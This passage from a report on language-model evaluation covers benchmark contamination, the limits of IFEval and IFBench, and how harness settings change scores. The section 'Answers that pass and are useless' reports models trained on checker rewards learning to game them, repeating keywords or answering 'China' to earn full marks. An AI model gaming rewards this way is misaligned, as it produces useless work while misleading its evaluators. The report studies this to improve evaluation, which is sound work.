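Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both copies on the benchmarks' training sets, without any test items, running SFT and GRPO as separate experiments. Any difference between a contaminated model and its clean copy should therefore come from the leak or from chance.

The researchers followed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout training. The contaminated copy's scores jumped when the test items appeared in its training data, more on MBPP than on GSM8K. The advantage then shrank as training continued on clean data. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, none of the model pairs showed a consistent difference. A developer who tested only the base models would have concluded that the leak had done no harm.

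The contaminated models' advantage came back after fine-tuning on clean data. They scored more than 2 points higher than their uncontaminated counterparts in every case except the smallest Qwen model's GSM8K score after SFT, and the largest difference was about 4 points. The MBPP results cover only the larger model of each family because the smaller models' coding scores were too noisy.

This can mislead fine-tuners who compare a model's scores before and after training. Suppose a clean model would improve from 40 to 50 percent on MBPP. A contaminated version also starts at 40, because the leak doesn't show before fine-tuning, but finishes at 53. The fine-tuner sees a 13-point improvement and has no reason to suspect that three of those points came from data someone else used months earlier. Searching the fine-tuning data for test items would not reveal the leak.

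After SFT, the contaminated models had an advantage on the leaked benchmarks but almost none on two others, HumanEval for code and GSMPlus for mathematics. After GRPO, they also had an advantage on HumanEval and GSMPlus, though a smaller one than on the leaked benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that models trained with GRPO can learn more general skills from leaked items. They suspect this is partly because the leaked items were high-quality examples and used the same prompt format as the evaluation.

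The conclusion is better supported for code than for mathematics, because GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions. A model trained on the GSM8K test set has already seen similar versions of every GSMPlus question, so an advantage on GSMPlus could also be due to contamination. HumanEval, the code benchmark, does not have this problem. The same weakness affects the finding that larger models show less purely local inflation after GRPO and more after SFT, because that finding comes from comparing GSM8K with GSMPlus.

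The differences are also small for tests of this size. Kocyigit and Yildirim give 95 percent confidence intervals that account for the limited number of questions, but not for variation between training runs with different random seeds. For 500 tasks and pass rates near 40 percent, their formula gives a margin of about 6 points either way, which is more than the largest difference they found. The main reason to believe the result is that nearly all the comparisons point the same way, in two model families and two subjects.

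This result and Anand's completion tests on MATH-500 suggest that fine-tuning can make a leak harder to detect while making the leaked data more useful for answering questions.

The finding on SFT is closer to the result of training Olmo 3 on exact copies, which did not improve HumanEval either. It seems to contradict the experiment in which SFT on semantic duplicates improved HumanEval as well, but the training data there were very different. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on new explanations and solutions from a stronger model, whereas the Qwen and Gemma models had seen only the original test items, long before fine-tuning.

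### Overlap in a current fine-tuning set

Contamination can also enter through the fine-tuning data. Several recent projects have used KodCode, a synthetic collection of programming problems with tests, for reinforcement learning. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) checked a version with about 10,000 problems for overlap with HumanEval and MBPP before training on it and testing on both benchmarks.

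They found one near-duplicate of a HumanEval task that they were confident about. Both problems require finding the words in a sentence that have a given number of consonants. The problems share a function name, `select_words`, and an example, "Mary had a little lamb". The solutions differ, so a search for matching code could have missed the connection.

Shibaev and colleagues set aside 156 candidate problems, about 1.6 percent of the set. They stress that these include uncertain matches and common elementary exercises, so not all are confirmed leaks. They had run into the "flatten a list" problem and chose to remove the doubtful cases, a small loss when thousands of other problems remain. KodCode's developers had earlier reported 94 potentially contaminated questions in the larger original collection.

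Other users of KodCode may not have taken this step. Shibaev and colleagues examined the public code of several projects that trained on the set. In two, the code that loads the problems does not remove overlaps with benchmarks, and the others had not published that part of their code. The teams may have filtered the data beforehand, so this does not prove that any reported score is too high. But a fine-tuner who trains on KodCode and reports MBPP+ cannot assume that someone has already removed the overlap, and a search for matching strings would probably miss most of it.

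## Does a high IFEval score show that a model follows instructions?

A high IFEval score shows that a model can satisfy 25 kinds of checkable constraint. It is weaker evidence that the model can satisfy other kinds, and it does not measure whether the model did the task that the constraints apply to.

### Why the templates matter more than the prompts

Developers can train a model for IFEval without using its public prompts, because a script can attach the benchmark's 25 instruction templates to other requests. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Training on a request to explain in at least 350 words how bees make honey gives a model practice with the same constraint, but a search for matching strings would not link the two prompts.

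Developers openly build training data that resembles IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list for its Nemotron-4 340B model. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) notes that an instruction-following dataset from Tulu 3, an open family of fine-tuned models, has the same structure as IFEval.

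Decontamination usually covers only the prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,011 examples, of which 12,000 come from the Tulu 3 dataset, after filtering them for overlap with IFEval's prompts. Such a filter leaves the templates in place, though they don't seem to have helped much in this case. With ordinary next-token training, the model scored 70.2 percent on prompt-level strict accuracy, while Dong and colleagues report 73.0 for the same model without this fine-tuning. The two papers may have used different settings.

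When IFEval's checkers also serve as RLVR rewards, the training reward and the test apply exactly the same rule.

The request about bees could count as a semantic duplicate of the one about sleep under the definition used for MBPP, but any developer would write a request like it to teach a model about word limits. The important question is whether the model also gets better at constraints outside the 25 in IFEval.

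### New constraints: IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025 to test this. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Most prompts combine a constraint with a real user's request from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Programs mark the answers, as in IFEval.

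Many leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 80 percent on IFEval but below 50 percent on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on a new training method, reports prompt-level strict accuracy of 87.8 percent on IFEval and 38.7 percent on IFBench for GPT-4.1, and 86.4 and 39.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models date from 2025, so these figures do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Artificial Analysis still includes IFBench among the tests it runs, according to its *All evaluations* page.

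Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone does not prove this, because the researchers also chose their constraints to be difficult. Starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither. To separate overfitting from difficulty, a test would need new constraints that are as easy as IFEval's. Training experiments provide better evidence, because they show which scores change when a model is trained on particular constraints.

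### What training on checkable constraints improves

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain. They added these and IFEval's constraints to ordinary requests, up to six per request, and trained a model with GRPO, rewarding it for satisfying them. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoint. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare the tested model's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers, MMLU tests knowledge, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

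| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 | +0.2 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. Its starting scores belong to the finished Tulu 3 model, whereas the training began from an earlier checkpoint.)

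The model became much better at satisfying constraints, including some it had not been trained on, but its answers to general requests became worse. Someone who looked only at IFEval would have seen the 11-point improvement but not the decline.

The contrast is more extreme for a Qwen2.5-7B base model that received only this training. It scored 87.8 percent on IFEval, the same as *STAIF* reports for GPT-4.1, although the two papers may calculate the score differently. It scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3 percent of GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute these low scores to its lack of other post-training. Even so, the result shows that a model can match GPT-4.1 on IFEval and still be of little use as an assistant.

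The two instruction-following benchmarks also rank these models differently. The Tulu model scored higher than the Qwen model on IFEval (92.2 against 87.8) but lower on IFBench (44.6 against 53.7).

Another experiment compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both runs used the same prompts and started from the same Tulu checkpoint. GRPO finished 10.0 points ahead on IFEval but only 1.3 points, or about four prompts, ahead on IFBench. A large lead on constraints practised in training can therefore nearly disappear on new ones.

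Pyatkin and colleagues also varied how many of IFEval's 25 templates they included in training, adding 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 to the 29 IFTrain constraints used in every run. The model scored highest on IFEval when trained on all 25. The number of IFEval templates had less effect on its IFBench score.

A further test used the same templates with different numbers. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range, so part of what a model learns depends on the numbers it has practised. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on the same range, so developers can benefit from IFEval's templates without copying its exact ranges.

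The model did clearly worse on IFEval when the whole category of length or keyword constraints was left out of training. Leaving out letter case or formats such as JSON barely changed the score. The result for formats is unsurprising, since the checkpoint already satisfied 94 percent of those constraints before training.

Some of the 19-point gain on IFBench may come from practice on near-duplicates of the test constraints, as with IFEval's templates, rather than from a general skill. One template, which requires a keyword at a certain position in a certain sentence, appears in both IFTrain and IFBench in almost the same words. IFTrain also has a constraint that requires a palindrome, where IFBench requires at least ten, and one that requires copying the text between two character positions, where IFBench uses word positions.

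### The same request in ten versions: IFEval++

A model could also do well on IFEval because it handles these particular prompts better than similar ones. In December 2025, Dong and colleagues tested this with IFEval++, which contains their corrected versions of the 541 original prompts and nine variants of each. Three variants reword the request, three add a constraint that the checker does not score, and three change the task or the original constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

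Dong and colleagues' metric, reliable@k, credits a model for a group of k related prompts only if it passes all of them. Reliable@10 is the percentage of the 541 groups in which the model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4 percent. Dong and colleagues describe this as a fall of 18.3 percent, which is relative; the difference is 17.5 percentage points.

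Part of this drop comes from the metric. Suppose a model has a 95.9 percent chance of passing any prompt, and its failures are independent of each other. Its chance of passing ten prompts in a row is

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, or 66 percent.

A model with no sensitivity to wording could therefore have a reliable@10 of 66 percent. GPT-5 did better, presumably because its failures cluster on the same difficult requests. If it either passed or failed all ten versions of each request, its reliable@10 would be 95.9 percent.

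The same calculation helps compare models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8 percent, going from 58.0 to 22.2 percent. If its failures were independent, it would have passed fewer than 1 percent of the groups. Its large drop therefore mostly reflects its low starting accuracy and does not show that it is unusually sensitive to wording.

To see how much of the drop comes from chance, Dong and colleagues had some models answer each original prompt ten times, with random sampling. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1 percent of prompts in a single attempt and 85.6 percent in all ten attempts. Its reliable@10 was 71.0 percent, so changing the prompts lowered the score by much more than repeating them did. (The comparison is not exact, because the model answered the variants with greedy decoding.)

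Rewording alone had a small effect. Llama-3.3-70B passed the original and all three rewordings for 88.9 percent of requests, only 3.2 points below its score on the originals. The figure was 80.0 percent when the variants added a constraint and 80.6 percent when they changed the request. The model evidently does not depend much on IFEval's exact wording. It has more trouble when the request changes, but some of the changed requests are harder, such as one for "around 450 words", which rules out answers that are too long as well as too short.

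Faulty variants may also lower reliable@10. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them, and a single impossible variant makes its whole group impossible to pass. If 1 percent of the variants were faulty and the faults were spread at random, about 9 percent of groups would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues reply that most groups must be valid because GPT-5 scores 78.4 percent. That is true, but some of the remaining groups could still contain faults.

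IFEval++ uses the same templates as IFEval, so it offers little protection against training on them. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing exact copies of the test variants. The model's reliable@10 rose from about 35 to more than 45 percent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered it slightly.

### Answers that pass and are useless

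IFEval's checkers ignore content, so a response to the prompt about Raymond III of Tripoli could pass by repeating a single word 300 times, with no commas and three of the repetitions highlighted.

Zhou and Shbita tested a "model" that answers every prompt with "AAA", and it scored 17.55 on IFEval. The answer satisfies some instructions because it contains no commas or lowercase letters and stays below any word limit. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a published score of 19.72. Very low IFEval scores therefore do not show even a minimal ability to follow instructions.

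Real models can learn similar shortcuts if they are trained with the checkers as the reward. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a model trained this way was asked how much a flower shop should lower its prices to maximise its profit. The answer had to have at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight at least six sections. The model wrote the keywords over and over in bold and never addressed the question.

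Goldstein and colleagues followed this process during training by applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B with IFTrain's constraints and examining its answers to held-out prompts. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38 percent of the answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80 percent of the maximum reward. When a prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks. IFBench includes the same limit on repeated words, so this answer would satisfy that constraint there too.

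After 180 steps, this model's score had risen by 5.2 points on IFEval and 16.0 on IFBench. It had fallen by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench, two benchmarks whose criteria cover content as well as form. These small declines could be due to chance, but a model that had become much better at following instructions should have improved on both benchmarks.

For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, in which most of the reward depends on whether the answer includes the requested content. Its answers stayed at several hundred words. Its scores rose by 1.1 points on IFEval, 0.8 on IFBench, and less than a point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. The model that had learned to answer "China" scored higher on IFEval, so someone choosing between the two by that score would pick it.

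The datasets also differ in topics and prompt formats, so the content reward may not be the only cause. However, a version of LIFT-Train with IFEval-style prompts did not make answers shrink either, which suggests that the reward caused the difference.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a reward model, which scores the general quality of an answer. If an answer earned a reward V for its constraints and the reward model scored it at S, the final reward was

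- V + 1 if V was positive and S was above 7,
- V − 0.5 if V was positive and S was 7 or lower,
- V if V was zero or negative.

The Tulu model then scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. Compared with training on constraints alone, this preserved most of the AlpacaEval score, but the IFBench gain fell from 19.1 points to 4.5. These scores were measured after 1,100 training steps, while the paper's runs typically lasted about 2,000, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

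Newer models still have some of these problems. In LIFT-Bench, the test that accompanies LIFT-Train, models write a document on a given topic and are scored on both form and content. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the prompt included an outline and each constraint applied to one section. When every constraint applied to the whole response, as in IFEval, it averaged 0.71, and no tested model averaged above 0.84.

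These lower scores may not be due to the models alone. Goldstein and colleagues did not check each task for conflicting constraints, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 at 0.71. The language model that judges content is also lenient, accepting 45 of 78 answers that human annotators rejected.

### Instruction tuning that does not raise IFEval

IFEval scores can also stay flat or fall after training meant to improve instruction following. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, studied this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In Zou's clearest example, fine-tuning on instruction data lowered prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 0.250 to 0.143. It also raised the score on a test with numerical answers, which the training did not target, from 0.133 to 0.632.

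The drop in IFEval score may be due to chance. The reported accuracies of 0.250 and 0.143 match 7 and 4 correct prompts out of 28, and the instruction-level figures match 15 and 13 constraints out of 48. If Zou tested on so few prompts, the decline amounts to three prompts. The starting score is also low for a modern model, possibly because of a problem with the prompt format or other settings.

Zou found a similar pattern with other random seeds and base models, but not in every case. The summary measure for these runs, the gain on the numerical test minus the gain on IFEval, was clearly positive for three models and slightly negative for a fourth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A large gain on the numerical test can make this measure positive even if the IFEval score did not fall. Zou's results are therefore better evidence that "instruction-tuned" is an unreliable label than that instruction tuning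 lowers IFEval scores.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* provides stronger evidence that IFEval scores can fall while general answer quality improves. It compares methods for selecting the best examples from an instruction dataset. Training on the selected examples improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but in all four settings the model trained on the full dataset did best on IFEval. In one setting, a Llama model scored 48.8 with all the data and between 34.1 and 42.4 with selected subsets. The paper suggests that following constraints depends more on how much the data covers than on its quality.

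### What the score is still good for

Checkable constraints matter in practice. A program that expects JSON will fail if the model adds a sentence outside the JSON, and an applicant with a 300-word limit cannot submit 400 words. Dong and colleagues argue that satisfying the constraints is necessary but not sufficient for following the whole prompt. On this view, a low IFEval score is more informative than a high one, if the test was set up properly. A model that breaks many simple constraints is not following instructions reliably, however good its answers are otherwise.

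Training on constraints also transfers in part. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) openly used 433 of IFEval's prompts to build training data and kept the other 108 for testing. The table compares its DPO results with those of Goldstein and colleagues, who trained on IFTrain.

| Model | Training constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
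|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | IFEval | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | IFEval | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Goldstein and colleagues) | IFTrain | 71.2 → 76.4 | 27.0 → 43.0 |

All three models improved on both benchmarks, so they learned more than the specific constraints they were trained on. But the amount of transfer varied widely. Training on IFEval's constraints raised the Qwen model's IFEval score by 19.5 points and its IFBench score by 5.5. Training on IFTrain, whose constraints are closer to IFBench's, raised the IFBench score more than the IFEval score. The two studies used different algorithms, so the constraints may not explain the whole difference. The result also depends on the model, since the Llama model gained more on IFBench than on IFEval.

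Li and colleagues also tested the models on FollowBench, which includes constraints, such as style and situation, that a program cannot easily check. The Qwen model's score rose from 50.9 to 55.4 and the Llama model's from 51.5 to 55.1. The Qwen model therefore gained nearly 20 points on IFEval but less than 5 on a broader test of the same skill.

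## How much do few-shot examples, prompt format and answer extraction change the score?

Changing the settings of an evaluation harness can move the same model's score by 20 points or more. Base models are especially sensitive to these settings. Fine-tuned models usually vary less, as long as the test uses a format they learned in training. This is a problem when comparing scores before and after fine-tuning, because the settings may lower only the first score.

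### One problem from prompt to mark

The *MATH-500* documentation page for EvalScope, an open-source harness, includes a sample problem from its version of the benchmark that asks for the length of side DE in a right-angled triangle where sin D = 0.7. The problem refers to a diagram, but the model receives only the commands that draw it. These put D at (√51, 7) and E at (0, 7), so a model can find the answer, √51, from the coordinates without using the sine.

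The harness first builds the prompt. EvalScope adds a request to reason step by step and box the final answer. Depending on the settings, a harness may also add worked examples and a chat template.

Next, the model generates its answer by greedy decoding or by sampling, where a "temperature" setting controls how much the samples vary. A base model may keep going after its answer and write another problem, so harnesses can cut off the output at a chosen string, such as "Problem:", as well as at a maximum length.

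Finally, the harness extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the reference answer, `\sqrt{51}`. An equivalence check should also accept `51^{1/2}`. If the model writes "DE is the square root of 51" without a box, the answer's score depends on whether the extraction rule has a fallback.

In lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used program, each task has a configuration file that sets the temperature, length limit, stop strings and extraction filters. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the file can also override the example count displayed with the results. A label such as "4-shot" may therefore not match the number of examples in the prompt.

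### The usual settings for each benchmark

EvalScope uses no worked examples by default for any of the three benchmarks, but studies of base models often do. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses four examples to test its base checkpoints on MATH-500. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model from the Russian company Yandex, uses one for MBPP.

For the coding tasks, prompts also differ in how many tests they include. EvalScope's *MBPP-Plus* includes all three of a task's original tests, while *Eval*, a public dataset of MBPP+ prompts for chat models, includes only one. Neither includes the extra tests that MBPP+ added. Inspect Evals' *MBPP*, part of a collection for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, uses the original benchmark, and its prompt includes all three tests used for scoring.

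A visible test can supply information that the description lacks. Task 20 is to check whether a number is "woodball", a typo for "Woodall". The test checks that `is_woodall(383)` returns True, so a model can infer that the task is about Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1 (383 is 6 × 64 − 1). A model given only the description would have little chance of solving it. Task 126 requires a function called `sum`, also the name of a Python built-in. If a model's solution tries to use the built-in inside that function, it will call itself instead and crash.

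Harnesses, like papers, differ in which IFEval metric they report. EvalScope uses prompt-level strict accuracy as the primary score, while Inspect Evals' *IFEval* averages all four official scores. If a model scored 70 percent (strict) and 74 percent (loose) at the prompt level, and 78 and 82 percent at the instruction level, EvalScope would report 70 percent and Inspect Evals 76 percent.

| Benchmark | Harness or study | Worked examples | Other settings |
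|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | EvalScope | None | Asks for a boxed answer and accepts equivalent numbers |
| MATH-500 | *Limite 1B* (2026) | Four | Lenient marking, averaged over four sampled answers |
| MBPP+ | EvalScope | None | Shows three tests, with a 20-second time limit |
| MBPP+ | *Eval* | None | Shows one test and asks for a code block |
| MBPP | Inspect Evals | Optional | Shows three tests and samples five programs at temperature 0.5 |
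| MBPP | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | One | Reports pass@1 and pass@5 |
| IFEval | EvalScope | None | Prompt-level strict accuracy |
| IFEval | Inspect Evals | None | Average of the four official scores |

### Correct answers that the harness cannot read

Suppose a model solves a share a of the problems, and the harness can read a share r of its answers. If correct and incorrect answers are equally readable, then

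score = a × r.

A base model that solves 70 percent of problems but gives a readable answer only 60 percent of the time scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42 percent. If fine-tuning raises the readable share to 98 percent and the model still solves 70 percent of problems, the score rises by 26.6 points to 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6 percent.

Fine-tuning can also lower the score of a model that has become better at solving problems. If the share of problems solved rises from 70 to 80 percent but the share of answers that can be extracted falls from 98 to 84 percent, the score falls from 68.6 to 67.2 percent.

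A harness that records unreadable answers makes the two effects easier to separate. In the first example, dividing 42 by 0.60 recovers the 70 percent. This calculation overstates a model's ability if unreadable answers are wrong more often than readable ones, which is plausible because a model that rambles until it reaches the length limit has failed to solve the problem.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the effect of answer extraction by scoring one set of outputs with three different rules. The outputs came from a single run of Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37 percent. Taking the number after "####", the marker GSM8K uses for final answers, gave 87.87 percent. The third rule looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation before falling back on the last number, and it gave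 54.59 percent because it often picked up an intermediate result.

These rules are cruder than extracting the boxed answer and checking it with math_verify, and Verma did not test a similar tool. However, MATH-500 answers also include roots, fractions and intervals, which leave more room for errors in reading and comparing than the plain numbers in GSM8K.

Extraction can also change which model scores highest. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Under a strict rule, Qwen3-8B scored highest of the three Qwen3 models, ahead of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. When a version of the same rule accepted more phrasings, Qwen3-14B came first and Qwen3-8B last.

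Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its question and reasoning again, followed by "Answer:", so that it states its conclusion in a simple form. This raised each model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over its best extraction rule. It also ranked the Qwen3 models by size, which they count in the method's favour, though a larger model need not do better on every test. Their stronger evidence is that, for 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with the regenerated answer far more often than with the extracted one.

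Besides using extra computation, the method sometimes produces a different answer from the one the model gave in its reasoning, so the second step can act as a new attempt at the question. It also lets a model guess when its reasoning was unfinished. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but guessing matters less on MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

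### Length limits

An answer that stops too early cannot pass, whatever the extraction rule. Verma varied the maximum length of Qwen3-8B's answers on GSM8K:

| Maximum tokens | Answers cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.85 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

The score at 512 tokens is higher than any of the three in the extraction experiment, which used the same model and limit, so the two experiments must have used different prompts or marking rules. In a separate test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens did not improve the score further.

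The token limit a test needs depends on the model as well as the benchmark. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4 percent. MATH-500 needs a higher limit than GSM8K. Wu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens in their tests of Qwen2.5, but the base version of Olmo-3-7B averaged about 4,800 tokens per response in a 2026 experiment with a much higher limit.

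A tight limit on output length can therefore create a false gain or hide a real one. SFT on short solutions may raise the score because more answers finish within the limit. RLVR that teaches a model to reason at greater length may lower the score, even if the model would solve more problems with a higher limit. Reporting the share of answers that reached the limit would reveal both effects.

### What worked examples teach

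A base model continues text, so solved problems in the prompt show it that a solution should follow the question, how long the solution should be, and where to put the final answer. The examples don't change the model's weights, and four of them are unlikely to teach it much mathematics.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the quality and length of few-shot examples substantially change the MATH-500 scores of both Yandex's models and other open base models. Longer worked solutions generally help, presumably because the model imitates their length and reasons in more detail. Yandex's researchers chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. They also found that MBPP scores depend on the prompt format and the number of examples.

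On harder problems, the researchers leave out few-shot examples because these can restrict how long a model reasons. Without examples, base models make many formatting errors, so the researchers sample many answers and count a problem as solved if any is correct. Even so, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse in this zero-shot setting than two other base models, from Qwen and Nvidia, so the researchers consider it less informative for GLM and DeepSeek.

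Fine-tuned models gain less from few-shot examples because they are already trained to answer questions and can usually follow a request to box the result. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-14B scored 77.2 percent on 1,000 MMLU questions with no examples and 75.2 percent with five. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the examples evidently did not help much.

Few-shot examples can also lower the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five different orders and got scores ranging from 35.8 to 69.8 percent, with the original order scoring lowest. Jo and colleagues measured 82.1 percent for the same model using the extraction rule that scored highest, so something in Verma's prompt or marking may have lowered all five scores. The range still shows that one can infer little from the label "5-shot" alone.

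It makes sense to test fine-tuned models without examples, because examples can push a model into a shorter or less suitable style of reasoning than the one it has learned, and because chatbot users rarely include solved problems in their prompts. Qwen's developers still used few-shot prompts for mathematics when they released Qwen2.5 in 2024, but *Sober Reasoning*, a standardised evaluation of reasoning models, used none in 2025.

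Zero-shot testing makes it harder to compare fine-tuned models with base models. It suits the fine-tuned model and may give the base model its lowest score, so the difference between them includes any gain the base model would have made from seeing a few examples. The four worked examples in *BoLT* already show the answer format, so a data mixture should be less likely to win merely by teaching it.

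### Chat templates

A chat template can lower the score of a base model that has had little or no training with it. Wu and colleagues tested several models on MATH-500 with and without each model's official template, using greedy decoding.

| Model | Without template (%) | With template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
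| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowered the two base models' scores by 22 and 28 points, but the fine-tuned Qwen models' scores by less than two. The apparent gain from Alibaba's post-training of Qwen2.5-7B therefore depends on whether the template is used. The MATH-500 score rises by 32 points with the template, from 40.0 to 72.2 percent, but by only 5 without it, from 67.6 to 72.8 percent.

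Plain text may make leaked problems easier for a base model to recall, so the higher score is not necessarily the better measure of its mathematical ability. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60 percent of each problem, the chat template cut its share of correct answers from 53.6 to 20.2 percent. Most web pages with MATH problems presumably do not contain chat markers, so the template makes the prompt less like the model's training text, and some of the 22-point difference may come from reduced recall.

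A harness can apply a template without the user noticing. EvalPlus has different prompts for base and chat models, and when it runs a model locally, it uses the chat prompt if the model's files include a chat template. The Qwen2.5 base models have an official template but the Llama3.1-8B base model does not, so comparing the two on MBPP+ with default settings would probably test Qwen as a chat model and Llama as a base model. The `--force-base-prompt` option prevents this.

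### The first words of the answer

Fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can change the score even more. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* and let the model write the rest. When the answer opened with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72 to 87 percent.

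Wang and colleagues found these openings without using any reference answers. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 MATH training problems, then kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

Opening with "Okay" works because of what followed the word in training. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training, opening with "Chicken" gave a score of 37.2 percent. Without the replacement, the same opening gave 2.4 percent and led the model to generate a problem about chicken nuggets.

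Extra length doesn't fully explain the gain. The "Okay" opening increased the average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as "Okay" and scored lower than no fixed opening. "Okay" also scored higher than no fixed opening when both had the same length limit of 1,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning changed Olmo-3-7B largely by raising the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and base models differed most in their first two tokens, and when the base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it reached about the same accuracy as the trained model. The training therefore made the model much more useful without a prompt, but most of the ability it revealed was already in the base model.

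*Limite 1B* shows that ending the prompt with a token that opens a block of reasoning can also change which of two checkpoints scores higher on MATH-500. The paper compares a base checkpoint with a "soup", a model made by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Without the token, the base checkpoint scored 60.70 percent and the soup 59.25. With it, the base checkpoint scored 73.40 percent and the soup 81.50.

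The same token lowered the base checkpoint's score on GSM8K from 80.52 to 46.10 percent. The researchers suspect this happened because the worked examples were in the style of MATH and did not suit the simpler GSM8K questions. Settings that work well on one mathematics test can therefore understate a model's ability on another.

### Understated starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that problems like these had made several RLVR methods look better than they were. They examined seven widely discussed papers and compared the scores reported for the untrained models with figures from Qwen's developers or *Sober Reasoning*. In most of the papers, the reported score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper evaluation.

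Chandak and colleagues suggest that the researchers could have obtained the missing points without training, for example by using a suitable prompt format, better answer extraction, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or few-shot examples. They acknowledge that comparing a zero-shot score after training with a few-shot score before it is not entirely fair, but argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

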